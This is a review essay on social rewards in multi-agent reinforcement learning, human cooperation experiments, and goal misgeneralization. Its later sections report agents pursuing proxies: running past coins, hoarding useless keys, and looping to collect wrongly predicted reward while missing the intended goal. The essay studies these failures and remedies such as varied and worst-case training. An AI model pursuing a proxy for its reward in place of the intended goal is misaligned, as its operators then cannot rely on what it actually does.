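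Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, offer a hint from Harvest itself. They combined concern for others with a taste for equal outcomes. For two agents, the utility is

$$u = \left(\alpha R_{\text{self}}^{\,\rho} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where $R$ stands for an agent's future points and $\alpha$ is the weight on its own. At $\rho = 1$, the agent simply adds the two weighted amounts. Lower values of $\rho$ make it dislike inequality. With $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, a split of 4 and 0 is worth as much as a split of 2 and 2 when $\rho = 1$, but only half as much when $\rho = 0.5$.

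With $\alpha = 0.3$, pairs of agents in Harvest collected more and more during training, but the performance of groups of five declined. Varying $\rho$ between 1 and −1 made no significant difference, and even an extreme value of −10 only partly prevented the decline. This fits the idea that a social reward strong enough for two agents can be too weak for five. However, five agents also put more pressure on the apples, so each agent may have needed to show more restraint.

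### Different payoffs

Madhushani and colleagues gave agents the same hand-set orientations in three two-player games. In each game, agents collect tokens for cooperating or defecting, and the tokens they carry when they meet determine their payoffs. A player that carries mostly tokens of one type gets close to the following:

| Game | Both cooperate | Cooperator meets defector | Defector meets cooperator | Both defect |
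|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The orientations were −15° (mildly spiteful), 0°, 60° and 75°. In all three games, agents with higher orientations carried a larger share of cooperative tokens. Because the agents learned each game from scratch, the experiment resembles a reward transfer test across payoffs, and the social reward kept steering them towards cooperation. But the researchers compared the tokens agents carried, not how the orientation affected the agents' own payoffs.

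Concern for others can also become useless when the payoffs change. In Externality Mushrooms, a five-player Melting Pot game, a red mushroom gives the eater 1 point, a green one gives 2 points shared among all five players, and a blue one gives 3 points shared among the other four. When Willis and colleagues made agents share rewards in this game, the group's total score fell slightly.

Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. A selfish agent that eats green mushrooms later profits when others eat the additional ones, so green is its best choice in the long run. Agents that trained in full groups from the start did not learn this and ate almost only red mushrooms. Agents that began alone and gradually gained partners did learn it, because a green mushroom gives the eater more when fewer players share it. Here the group size in which agents learned mattered more than any concern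 for others.

Some social rewards suit one type of dilemma better than another. Inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes, has two forms. Disadvantageous inequity aversion lowers an agent's reward when others are ahead, and advantageous inequity aversion lowers it when the agent is ahead. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, hand-coded both forms into agents' rewards. The dislike of being ahead worked particularly well in public-goods dilemmas, where someone has to clean up waste. In groups of five with this reward, two agents consistently cleaned up large amounts of it. The dislike of being behind worked better in commons dilemmas such as Harvest, where it led agents to punish those who took too much.

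Timing was part of the reason. When the researchers delayed the intrinsic reward for being ahead, its benefit disappeared. A social reward that compensates for a learner's short-sightedness can therefore fail, even if its weights stay the same, when information about how others are doing starts to arrive late.

Wei and colleagues compared their own reward with inequity aversion in groups of two. In Harvest, pairs with their reward collected 0.72 points per step, selfish pairs 0.49, and inequity-averse pairs 0.43. Inequity aversion, which had helped groups of five, thus did slightly worse in pairs than no social reward. Wei and colleagues picked a fairness setting for each game, $\rho = 0.2$ in Cleanup and $\rho = 0.6$ in Harvest, so their results show what a well-tuned reward can do in each game but not how a reward tuned for one would do in the other.

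In one experiment, the reward stayed the same while the payoff from cleaning changed. In a hard version of Cleanup, half of all attempts to clean failed. Both agents learned to clean in nine of ten runs of this version, compared with six of ten in the normal version. In the other runs, one agent cleaned while its partner ate apples without cleaning. Agents with this hand-set reward seem to have adapted to harsher conditions by sharing the work more often, although ten runs of each version are too few to rule out chance.

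### Evolution and relearning in changing games

In *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas* (Mintz and Fu, 2024), agents learn to play a public-goods game. Some die at random and the offspring of more successful agents replace them, so payoffs determine which inherited traits spread. The inherited trait is the agent's temperature, which sets how often it tries actions other than the one with the highest payoff so far. Temperature is a feature of the learning method, so the model includes evolution and learning but no social reward.

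The researchers calculated how the temperature would evolve in groups of three under a wide range of payoffs, assuming that mutations are rare and that each group learns until its behaviour settles. Depending on the game, the temperature rose, fell or settled at an intermediate level. It rose when full contribution returned more than 3 units to each player and two contributions already returned enough. With lower returns, it mostly fell.

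Selection can thus favour a trait in one public-goods game and remove it in another. How an agent learns therefore also depends on the game it evolved in, which complicates any test of its reward. An agent that rarely explores because exploring did not help in the old game may never discover that a new game has different payoffs, even if its social reward would suit the new game. However, as with the prey in Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, we cannot infer from the direction of selection how much fitness an agent would lose by keeping the old trait.

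Actual learners might not respond to small net rewards, such as the +0.08 and +0.05 in the public-goods table, as the calculation assumes. In another test, Mintz and Fu switched off births and deaths and let five agents learn a game in which contributing lowered the contributor's own payoff by a similarly small amount, 0.1. At fast learning rates and with little weight on the future, the agents still contributed about 85% of the time. Each agent's payoff depended mostly on what the other four did, which hid the small loss from contributing.

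*Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) gives the clearest comparison of a transferred reward with a transferred policy, using a reward that agents learned from a simulated caregiver. The caregiver rewards an agent for reaching a green square in a small grid, while the agent trains a network to predict this reward. When the caregiver leaves, the agent learns from the network's predictions instead. An agent without the network soon stops going to the square.

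The agents first learned in grids with one obstacle and then moved to grids with five. Those that continued to learn from the predicted reward did significantly better than those that kept their old policy, and about as well as agents whose caregiver had stayed. This supports the claim that a fixed reward can remain useful when conditions change, even where fixed behaviour does not.

The learned reward served the caregiver's goal only when the network had learned it well. When the network was trained on a twelfth of the data, the agents collected more and more predicted reward after the caregiver left, but reached the green square, the caregiver's goal, less and less often. Some moved in loops to which the network wrongly assigned reward. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also report that agents can internalize a reward for helping another agent reach its goal. But their main comparison of reward and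 policy tested a single agent in a new layout, without changing payoffs or partners.

### Unfamiliar partners

In the public-goods game, a change of partners can harm an agent while helping its group. When one sum-based agent plays with four players who always withhold ($N=5$, $m=3$), its net reward for contributing is still +0.08, so it contributes. It gets 0.6 instead of the 1 it would have received by withholding. Each of the others gets 1.6, and the group's total rises from 5 to 7.

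The reward now lowers the agent's fitness by 0.4 but raises the group's total payoff by 2, so it still serves fitness if selection acted on the group's total rather than on each agent's own payoff.

Willis and colleagues found the same conflict between agent and group in Commons Harvest. They took one policy from agents trained with shared rewards and one from agents trained on their own apples, froze both, and tested every possible mix of the two in groups of seven. Each additional cooperator raised the group's total, but an agent always collected more with the selfish policy, however many of the others were cooperating. This policy transfer test used behaviour learned from a hand-set reward. It does not show what the cooperators would have done if they had kept learning among selfish partners.

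In Clean Up, a lone cooperator also did little for its group, because two agents must clean at the same time to reduce the pollution. The group's total rose sharply only when a second cooperator joined, so selection on that total would not have preserved a reward that made one agent clean alone.

Training in Clean Up also produced an agent that cleaned full-time and ate no apples. Under the sharing agreement, it received part of every apple the others ate. A learner with an equally strong social preference would have had the same reason to clean, because it would have learned from the same reward signal, but its own payoff would have been zero if nobody gave it apples. Sharing rewards and caring about others' rewards can therefore lead to the same behaviour with opposite effects on the individual's fitness.

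### Rewards that respond to partners

The sum-based agent contributes whatever its partners do, but an inequity-averse agent may not. Suppose an agent dislikes being ahead, and loses 0.6 of the average amount by which it is ahead of the other players. If $k$ of the other four contribute, withholding puts the agent 1 unit ahead of each of them. With $m=3$, it contributes when

$$0.6 \times \frac{k}{4} > 0.4, \quad \text{that is, when at least three of the other four contribute}$$

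The right-hand side is what the agent loses by contributing, after it gets its own share back. This agent is safe among four players who withhold, because it also withholds and keeps its 1 unit.

The same caution can also end cooperation that would have benefited the players. In a group with one player who always withholds, the other four can go on contributing, and each gets 2.4. With two such players, each of the remaining three sees at most two others contribute, so all three stop. They then get 1 each, but would have got 1.8 if they had continued.

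Hughes and colleagues observed something similar in their agents. The dislike of being ahead maintained cooperation only when enough agents in the group had it. The dislike of being behind worked even when few agents had it, because those agents fined defectors soon after the offence. A population that disliked being behind could therefore keep cooperating with a larger number of selfish newcomers, provided its members could still punish them. If its members could no longer punish, their dislike of being behind would give defectors no reason to cooperate.

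Whether a prosocial agent is open to exploitation can also depend on the payoffs. An agent with an orientation of 60° values its partner's payoff at 1.73 times its own. Suppose it meets a partner that always defects, with the payoffs used by Madhushani and colleagues. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is worth 0 + 1.73 × 5 = 8.7 to the agent, and defecting is worth 1 + 1.73 × 1 = 2.7. The agent therefore cooperates and gets nothing, although defecting would have earned it 1 point. In the stag hunt, cooperating is worth 0 + 1.73 × 2 = 3.5, and defecting is worth 2 + 1.73 × 2 = 5.5. Here the agent defects and loses nothing, because the partner gets 2 points whether or not the agent cooperates.

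If partners with different social rewards behave differently, training with a mixture of them could prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners. McKee and colleagues found some support for this in two games, where agents trained in groups with varied orientations learned policies that generalized better than those of agents from groups with a single orientation.

Madhushani and colleagues tested the idea with partners the agents had never met. They froze their agents with varied orientations and trained a new agent, which had no social reward, to do as well as it could with them. They then froze the new agent and tested it with partners from Melting Pot 2.0. In the two-player games, some of these partners always cooperated or always defected, some copied the agent's last action, and some stopped cooperating for good after the agent defected. For comparison, the researchers trained other agents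 with selfish partners. An agent would score 1 if it had the best result in every test and 0 if it had the worst result in every test.

| Game | Trained with varied orientations | Trained with selfish partners |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 |

Training with the varied partners helped a little in the stag hunt, where the new agent learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In chicken, the agent also learned to respond to its partner, but most of the test partners tended to defect, and agents trained with selfish partners did better against this mix.

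In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents with social orientations had learned either to cooperate or to defect regardless of what their partner did. An agent trained with such partners earns most by always defecting, since the cooperators do not retaliate and the defectors will not start cooperating. The new agent, which had no social reward, learned to always defect and kept defecting against strangers who would have returned its cooperation. Unconditional cooperation in one generation of agents can thus lead the next to exploit it. These tests measured how the new agent's policy transferred, so they do not directly show how a prosocial agent would fare among strangers.

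## What human experiments show about unfamiliar conditions

People in laboratory games also deal with strangers under unfamiliar rules. Many give money away although nobody will learn what they did or be able to repay them, and in some experiments even the experimenter can't see who gave what. They may be misapplying a preference that serves them well in repeated dealings. Or the preference may suit one-shot dealings too, for example because it helped their ancestors' groups compete with others. They may also misunderstand how the game works.

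### What each explanation predicts

In a common version of the public-goods game, four players receive 40 money units each, and every unit contributed returns half a unit to the contributor. A player who wants only money should therefore contribute nothing. Since contributions can't go below zero, any mistake by such a player looks like generosity. Players who chose amounts at random would contribute half their money on average.

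| Change to the game | If people misapply a preference | If the preference suits one-shot games | If people are confused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners will meet again or can learn how a player behaved | little change | more giving, because it now also pays | little change, unless players understand why it matters |
| Players don't know that anyone else benefits | less giving | less giving | no change |
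| Players can learn from their own payoffs | no clear change | no clear change | less and less giving |

The first prediction for misapplied preferences applies only to the simplest form of the mismatch hypothesis, in which people treat every partner as a lasting one. Delton and colleagues' agents cooperated less when they believed a game was one-shot, but they still often cooperated. If people give less to strangers than to lasting partners, this is evidence against the simplest form but not against Delton and colleagues' version.

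### One meeting or many

People give less in one-shot encounters than in repeated ones. Fehr and Henrich describe an experiment by Gächter and Falk in which one player chose how much to cooperate and the other then responded. The second player cooperated much more when they kept the same partner for ten rounds than when they met ten different partners. In a public-goods game by Fehr and Gächter, players could pay to punish each other. They contributed 95% of their money in repeated play and 60 to 70% in one-shot play.

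People also respond quickly to a chance to build a reputation. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Fehr and Fischbacher had people respond to ten different proposers. In one condition, the proposers could see which offers the responder had rejected before. Responders could then benefit from a reputation for toughness, and 82% of them immediately raised the lowest offer they would accept. Nobody lowered it by a statistically significant amount.

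When Fehr and Henrich asked 120 people after a series of one-shot games, 96% said they had expected new partners in every round and believed that their identity would stay secret. These answers count against the objection that players never quite believe a game is anonymous or one-shot, but they can't rule out an unconscious expectation of meeting again. Fehr and Henrich reply that nobody has described this expectation precisely enough to test it, and that it fits poorly with how fast people adjust when the rules change.

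These results refute the claim that people can't tell strangers from partners, but they don't explain why players in one-shot games still contributed 60 to 70% of their money. The threat of punishment accounts for some of these contributions, but it implies that some players were willing to pay to punish a stranger.

Fehr and Henrich also ask why only some people are generous to strangers if such generosity is a maladaptation. In one-shot games where players move in turn, typically 40 to 60% of second movers repay cooperation, while a similar share keep everything. The objection is weak because people can differ in any inherited preference, whether or not it still serves fitness.

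### When the payoffs change

Fehr, Gächter and Kirchsteiger made it five times as expensive for players to reward or punish a partner. Players rewarded and punished less from the start, and their partners, expecting this, cooperated less. Fehr and Henrich take this as evidence against a mechanism that misfires blindly. But a preference with a fixed weight would produce the same adjustment, just as the flatmate with a weight of 0.4 stops cleaning when cleaning saves the others less time. We therefore can't tell from players' sensitivity to costs whether the weight suits dealings with strangers.

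People made a more surprising adjustment when Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr added responders to the ultimatum game. One responder, chosen at random from those who accepted, got the offer. Rejecting a stingy offer therefore punished the proposer only if everyone else rejected it too. A lone responder rejected offers of 20% with probability 0.8, but with five responders the probability fell to 0.15. If the other four each reject independently with that probability, all four reject about once in 2,000 games.

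Responders who expected all the others to reject a greedy offer were as likely to reject it as lone responders. Their wish to punish seems to have stayed the same, while their behaviour changed depending on what a rejection could achieve. Few people are likely to have played such a game before, so this is good evidence that a social preference can produce sensible behaviour under new rules.

Generosity towards a group can be much less responsive. Struwe, Blanco and Walker (2024), in *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, gave players 100 units each and let them make a single decision in groups of four. Each unit contributed returned either 0.4 or 0.8 units to every member. For a player who values a unit gained by someone else at $w$ units of their own, contributing is worthwhile when

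$$a\,(1+3w) > 1$$

where $a$ is the return to each member. At a return of 0.4, $w$ must be above 1/2, while at 0.8 it need only be above 1/12. Anyone with a weight between these values should switch from contributing nothing to contributing everything.

Yet contributions barely changed. Players gave 40 to 50% of their money at either return. With the same starting money, those with the higher return gave 0.7 percentage points less, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.4 to +5.0. When the researchers halved the starting money so that the greatest possible gain stayed the same, players gave 4.7 points more, which was also not a significant difference. The results were similar for students and the general population, online and in the laboratory, and in a second study where contributions also benefited people who could not contribute.

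Players' expectations of how much others would give did predict their contributions, and these expectations did not rise with the return. Struwe and colleagues suggest that people were reciprocating the contributions they anticipated. If so, the players were following something closer to a rule about matching others than a preference over payoffs. People following such a rule would adjust to new payoffs only if their expectations of others also changed.

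This finding doesn't generalize to all cooperation. Struwe and colleagues report that in many earlier experiments, people who made repeated decisions or considered several scenarios contributed more when returns were higher. Two studies of one-time prisoner's dilemmas also found that people cooperated more when mutual cooperation paid better. People may need experience, or a simpler choice, before the payoffs affect how generous they are.

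### Contributions by mistake

To measure confusion, researchers can have people play without knowing that anyone else is involved. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* (2022) describes how Burton-Chellew and colleagues let participants put between 0 and 40 virtual coins into a black box, which returned an amount calculated from what they had put in. Participants did not know that they were in a group, so they could not have been trying to help it. Yet they contributed about as much as people who knew they were playing a public-goods game. When the researchers made it clearer how contributions benefited others, players contributed less.

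Of the three explanations, only confusion predicts this result. However, equal contributions may not come from the same motive. Someone may put coins into a mysterious box to find out what it does, but contribute to a group to help. The experiment shows that people can contribute the usual amount without any social preference, so the size of contributions alone doesn't measure generosity.

Confusion could also explain why contributions usually fall over repeated rounds. Fehr and Henrich favour another explanation, that people become disappointed with each other. About half the participants in one experiment contributed more when they expected others to do so, while about 30% always contributed nothing. Suppose half of a large group match the average they expect and the rest give nothing. If the matchers expect an average of 20 units, the actual average is 10. They then expect 10, the average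 falls to 5, and cooperation collapses although nobody's preferences have changed.

The other explanation is that players contribute at first because they misunderstand the game, then learn from their own payoffs that contributing loses money. Most experiments show players both their own payoffs and the others' choices, so either could cause the decline in contributions. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) separated the two kinds of information in an experiment with 616 participants and concluded that learning from payoffs mattered more. *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and West) reached a similar conclusion from data on 237 published games.

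A single decision in the laboratory resembles a policy transfer test, because people bring habits they learned elsewhere. Repeated rounds are more like a reward transfer test, because people can learn new behaviour while keeping the same preferences. If contributions fall because players learn what earns them most, they soon unlearn any misplaced habit, and their concern for others' payoffs is too weak to keep them contributing. Contributions may instead fall because conditional cooperators stop giving to selfish partners, in which case a social preference is protecting them from exploitation.

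Researchers still disagree about how much confusion there is. G. Wang and colleagues (2024) let people play only after they had answered every question about the rules correctly, and found that just 2.5 to 4% misunderstood the game. In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) point out that 74% of participants in one of the two studies still got a different question wrong, which asked whether the contribution that earns a player most in a single round depends on what the others contribute. The correct answer is no, but someone who thinks contributing could persuade the others to give more in the same round would say yes.

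Strømland and colleagues also cite an experiment with 2,042 people by Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström, in which about 40% answered a question similar to Wang's incorrectly despite having passed a quiz. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that people in Wang's study contributed substantially even when their partners were computers. Measured confusion also depended on whether people were asked to give to a common fund or take from it. So the quizzes don't reliably remove confusion, and the percentage of people confused in one design is weak evidence about other designs.

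But confusion can't account for all generosity. Many people still give in a dictator game, where a player simply decides how much to hand over and there is little to misunderstand. In the study by Struwe and colleagues, players who said they wanted to increase everyone's welfare contributed about 24 percentage points more of their money than those who did not, a difference that random mistakes would not produce. Camerer (2013), in *Experimental, cultural, and neural evidence of deliberate prosociality*, argues from varied games, cultures and studies of the brain that people are prosocial, not mistaken. Confusion and prosociality can both occur in the same group, and the public-goods game is particularly poor at distinguishing them.

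### Habits, haste and known partners

If people carry over preferences from repeated dealings, more experience of such dealings should make them more generous to strangers. In a laboratory experiment, Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) found that people who had just played long repeated games, in which cooperation paid, were more generous in later one-shot games than people who had played short repeated games. This is some of the best evidence that generosity carries over from one setting to another. But these habits formed within a single session, so the experiment shows that people misapply what they have recently learned, not that they inherited a preference that no longer fits.

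Rand and colleagues had earlier proposed that people cooperate by intuition and become selfish when they stop to think. In the game with 40 money units, people who decided faster also contributed more. *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (2015) challenges the inference from speed to intuition, because a choice can also be quick when it is easy. If contributing costs little, a generous person may decide faster than a mildly selfish one, and if it costs a lot, the selfish person may be faster. Making people hurry is a better test, but when laboratories later repeated that experiment on a large scale and counted everyone they had told to hurry, the difference in contributions almost disappeared. The speed of decisions therefore gives little support to the idea that generosity towards strangers is an automatic response carried over from another setting.

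If players prefer to help familiar people, they should also give more when they can see that their partners are familiar. *Disclosing Group Members' Identities Reduces Cooperation* (2025) reports a one-shot public-goods game played for real money by groups of four in Namibian villages. Some players knew only that their partners were among the 11 other people in their part of the workshop, and never found out which ones. Others sat with their partners. Contributions were secret in both conditions, so players could not gain a reputation by giving more.

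Players who could see their partners contributed less. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a familiar face is enough to trigger generosity suited to lasting relationships. People may have known some of their neighbours well enough to expect little from them. A single experiment can't settle this, but it shows that replacing strangers with known partners need not increase cooperation.

### Larger groups and other societies

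The return on each contribution usually shrinks as a group grows, so an experimenter has to hold this return fixed to isolate the effect of group size. When Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) did so, groups of 40 and 100 contributed at least as much as groups of 4 and 10.

Being in a large group therefore does not by itself make people less generous. This fits the idea that people care about the average gain of the others, since a fixed return gives each of them the same gain in a group of any size. If people cared about the total gain, they would contribute more as the group grew. In real groups, the return often falls as the group grows, which makes it harder to tell whether people are responding to the group's size or to the lower return. Struwe and colleagues also note that group size affects behaviour differently in prisoner's dilemmas and public-goods games.

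Comparisons between societies show that some social preferences are widespread but vary in strength. Fehr and Henrich report that people reject low offers in ultimatum games in countries including Israel, Japan, Russia, Indonesia and the United States. In one Indonesian study, the sum at stake equalled three months' income. How much people cooperate also varies between societies, which supporters of cultural group selection see as evidence that groups have different norms for competition between groups to act on.

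Raihani and Bshary are not convinced by this explanation. Later studies found about as much variation between communities of the same culture as earlier ones found between cultures, and local population and ecology could explain it. They also point out that competition between groups should favour generosity only towards members of one's own group. An anonymous partner in a laboratory could equally be an outsider, so competition between groups does not yet explain why players treat such partners as insiders.

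Some philosophers use the same idea to make a different mismatch argument. They hold that people evolved in small warring bands that rewarded kindness to insiders and hostility to outsiders, and that the psychology this produced is a poor fit for large, open societies. Critics replied in 2021 that both the history and the psychology in this argument are disputed. The archaeological record lacks evidence of widespread fighting between groups in the period concerned, and some recent foragers belong to networks of well over a thousand people. Experiments have also found no correlation between how much people cooperate with insiders and how hostile they are to outsiders.

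The critics also object to how people identify mismatches. Human behaviour is so varied that a writer can pick a disposition they already dislike, find an ancient setting in which it might have been useful, and call it a relic. This is a good reason to demand evidence about both the old conditions and the new ones before calling any preference mismatched. It doesn't refute the mismatch hypothesis about generosity to strangers, which makes its own predictions.

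### Why a loss in the laboratory is not a loss of fitness

Laboratory games leave out several things that can make helping a stranger benefit the helper. Raihani and Bshary emphasize that people outside the laboratory can usually choose their partners. Someone who helps a stranger may find a good partner or impress an onlooker who later wants to work with them, and others may hear about the help through gossip. Someone who doesn't help loses these opportunities without finding out about them.

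Payoffs may also differ outside the laboratory. Suppose a snowdrift blocks two drivers. Getting home is worth 3 points to each, and clearing the drift takes 1 point of effort. If one driver refuses to dig, the other gains 2 points by digging alone and nothing by waiting, so helping a selfish stranger is the best choice even if the two never meet again. Raihani and Bshary suggest that many real public goods resemble this game more than the usual laboratory one, because a few contributions provide most of the benefit.

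Strangers can also exchange help in small pieces. Suppose two traders each have ten baskets that the other wants. If one hands over all ten at once, the other can take them and give nothing back. If they take turns handing over one basket at a time, neither can lose more than one before stopping. They can then respond to each other many times in a single meeting, whereas most laboratory games allow one decision, with no chance to adjust it.

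People who give in a laboratory may therefore be following a preference that still benefits them elsewhere. The game measures how much money they give up by following it when the experimenter has removed the usual benefits. In the study by Struwe and colleagues, a player who contributed everything at the lower return gave up 60 units, worth £1.20, in a session that lasted about 20 minutes. Even when three months' income is at stake, the experiments do not track how the money affects anyone's survival or number of children.

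Behaviour in games may not predict behaviour towards real resources. Among Indian villagers, how people played a public-goods game did not predict who would exploit a valuable public good. A person who gives generously in one setting may give little in another, so the amount someone gives up in a game is not a measure of what they gain and lose from generosity over a lifetime.

Counting descendants as well would not be enough to show how a preference affects fitness, because experimenters can randomly assign people to games but not to inherited preferences. Generous people may differ from selfish ones in wealth, health or social circle, and any of these could affect how many children they have. Researchers would have to compare people who differed in the preference but were otherwise alike.

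## Whether more varied selection prevents the failure

Selection can remove a proxy only if pursuing it lowers fitness somewhere in the selection environment. One proposed remedy is therefore to select in more varied conditions, including some where the proxy and fitness favour different behaviour. For example, if a few of the public-goods games had returned less than the players put in, agents with a reward for contributing would have scored worse than agents with a reward for others' payoffs.

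No study seems to have tested more varied selection on an evolved social reward. The evidence comes from agents that act alone. In some experiments, researchers train a policy on the right goal and observe what it pursues in new conditions. In others, they search for a reward and give it to new learners.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that keep their skills in new conditions but use them for the wrong goal. They first called this "objective robustness failure", then adopted Rohin Shah's term "goal misgeneralization", which is also the title of a 2022 paper by Shah, Varma and colleagues. They formally define an agent as having misgeneralized if its movements are better described as pursuing some goal than as a routine without one, but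 it scores badly on the intended goal.

Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. Heading for the right-hand end and heading for the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, so training had not favoured either one.

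They then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often agents missed the coin and ran to the end, and a larger share helped more. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. Training therefore only had to separate the coin from the end of the level, without including every position the agents would meet later.

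An agent's score may not show what it is pursuing. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always on the right got it in 59.13% of levels where the coin was placed randomly. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. The difference may only reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. To account for accidental collection, Langosco and colleagues had calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin.

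The proxy was harder to remove in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese. The researchers first put the cheese in the upper right corner, then anywhere in a region around that corner. As they enlarged the region, the mouse got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but it kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

In a third game, agents collected keys that each opened one chest, and only opening chests earned points. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, agents went out of their way to collect all the keys, although half were useless. The key is closer to a social reward than the coin is because, like a partner's goodwill, it is valuable only for what it brings later.

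Behaviour in new conditions can also differ from the values an agent has learned. The CoinRun agent had a separate network that estimated future reward, and its estimate was highest at the wall where the coin used to be. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there. The policy had learned a different proxy from the one the value network had learned, which is one more reason not to judge a reward by a transferred policy alone.

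### When an average leaves the proxy in place

The 2% that helped so much in CoinRun is not a general threshold. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a proxy can survive training if distinguishing levels are rare enough. Their setting has these parts:

- $\Lambda^{\text{Train}}$ and $\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}$ are the distributions of levels in training and in later use. A share $\alpha$ of the training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of the later levels are distinguishing.
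- $C$ is the margin by which those levels are distinguishing, measured in return on the true goal.
- $V^R(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ on the true goal $R$, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- $\varepsilon$ is how far short of the best result training may stop, since real training rarely finds the exact optimum.

Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes average return. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, there is a policy $\pi$ that is optimal for the proxy in later use and satisfies both

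$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Train}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Train}}) - \varepsilon$$

and

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) < \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) - \beta C$$

The policy passes training but afterwards falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best. Suppose 1% of training levels and 90% of later levels are distinguishing, with a margin of 0.5, and training stops within 0.02 of the best average. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 point on each distinguishing level, so its training average is at most 0.01 below the best. In later use, its average is more than 0.45 below the best. The theorem shows only that training may accept such a policy. Which policy training finds depends on what the learner picks up most easily.

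Their second theorem replaces the average with the worst case. Write $G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$ for the regret of a policy, its shortfall from the best possible return on the levels in $\Lambda$. Training now looks for the policy whose largest regret, over every distribution of levels, is as small as possible. If a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum,

$$\max_{\Lambda} G^R(\pi;\Lambda) \le \min_{\pi'} \max_{\Lambda} G^R(\pi';\Lambda) + \varepsilon$$

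then it also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in later use:

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}}) - \varepsilon$$

This is true because a policy that can see which level it is in can do the best thing in each, so the smallest possible worst regret is zero. A policy whose worst regret is within $\varepsilon$ of zero has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any distribution of levels, including the later one. In the example, the policy that pursues the proxy has a regret above 0.5 on some levels, so it fails the test however rare those levels are.

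This guarantee requires that every level the agent will meet later be among those that training can choose from, and that the reward in distinguishing levels correctly favour the true goal. Training must also come close to minimizing the worst regret, and the policy must be able to observe which level it is in. If it cannot, some regret may be unavoidable, and the guarantee then weakens by the difference between the unavoidable regret in the worst case and in later use.

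The experiments used three small grid games, two with a mouse looking for cheese and one with keys and chests. Levels that distinguished the proxy from the intended goal made up between 0.001% and 10% of the training levels. Agents trained to maximize average reward across levels pursued the proxy until that share reached about 10% in two of the games and about 1% in the third.

The researchers approximated the worst case with programs that estimate the agent's regret on each level and keep training the agent on the levels where the estimate is highest. In the game where cheese is usually in the corner, all the programs prevented the failure when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most advanced program also made altered copies of high-regret levels. When it could calculate the best possible score exactly, it prevented the failure in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000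 was distinguishing.

Using regret to find an agent's mistakes requires some estimate of the best achievable score. Without the exact score, the program had to estimate it from the best result of any earlier attempt. In the keys-and-chests task, few attempts scored well by chance when chests were rare, so the program underestimated how badly the agent was doing there and did worse than ordinary training.

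### Learned rewards that carried over

While these experiments varied the conditions in which a policy learned, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, varied the conditions in which they developed an intrinsic reward. Each agent started with a random policy, learned only from that reward and had a lifetime of a fixed number of episodes. The researchers adjusted the reward by gradient steps, rather than by copying and mutation, to increase the extrinsic reward that agents collected over their lifetimes.

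In one world, an agent could visit three objects, A, B and C. In each lifetime, the researchers drew A's value from the range −1 to 1, B's from −0.5 to 0, and C's from 0 to 0.5. A fixed liking for A would have been useful in some lifetimes and harmful in others. The reward that emerged encouraged agents to try A and C in the first few episodes, then keep returning to whichever was better. It always discouraged them from visiting B, which was never worth visiting.

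This reward also helped agents learn when they differed from those it had developed with. Some had their controls switched, so that the action for left moved them right. Others could also move diagonally, and others used a different learning method. Policies that other methods had trained to adapt quickly did poorly with switched controls, even though one of these methods had worked better than the reward when nothing changed.

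The result supports the view that a reward can carry over where a policy fails. But a new way of moving changes only how an agent gets things, and the same things are still worth getting. The reward also had an advantage that most evolved social rewards lack, because the network that computed it received the agent's whole history, including the extrinsic reward it had collected. When Zheng and colleagues limited the network to the current step, agents did much worse. The reward network in Wang's Cleanup experiment had only a fading record of recent points, so it could hardly track whether a partner repaid help over a long period.

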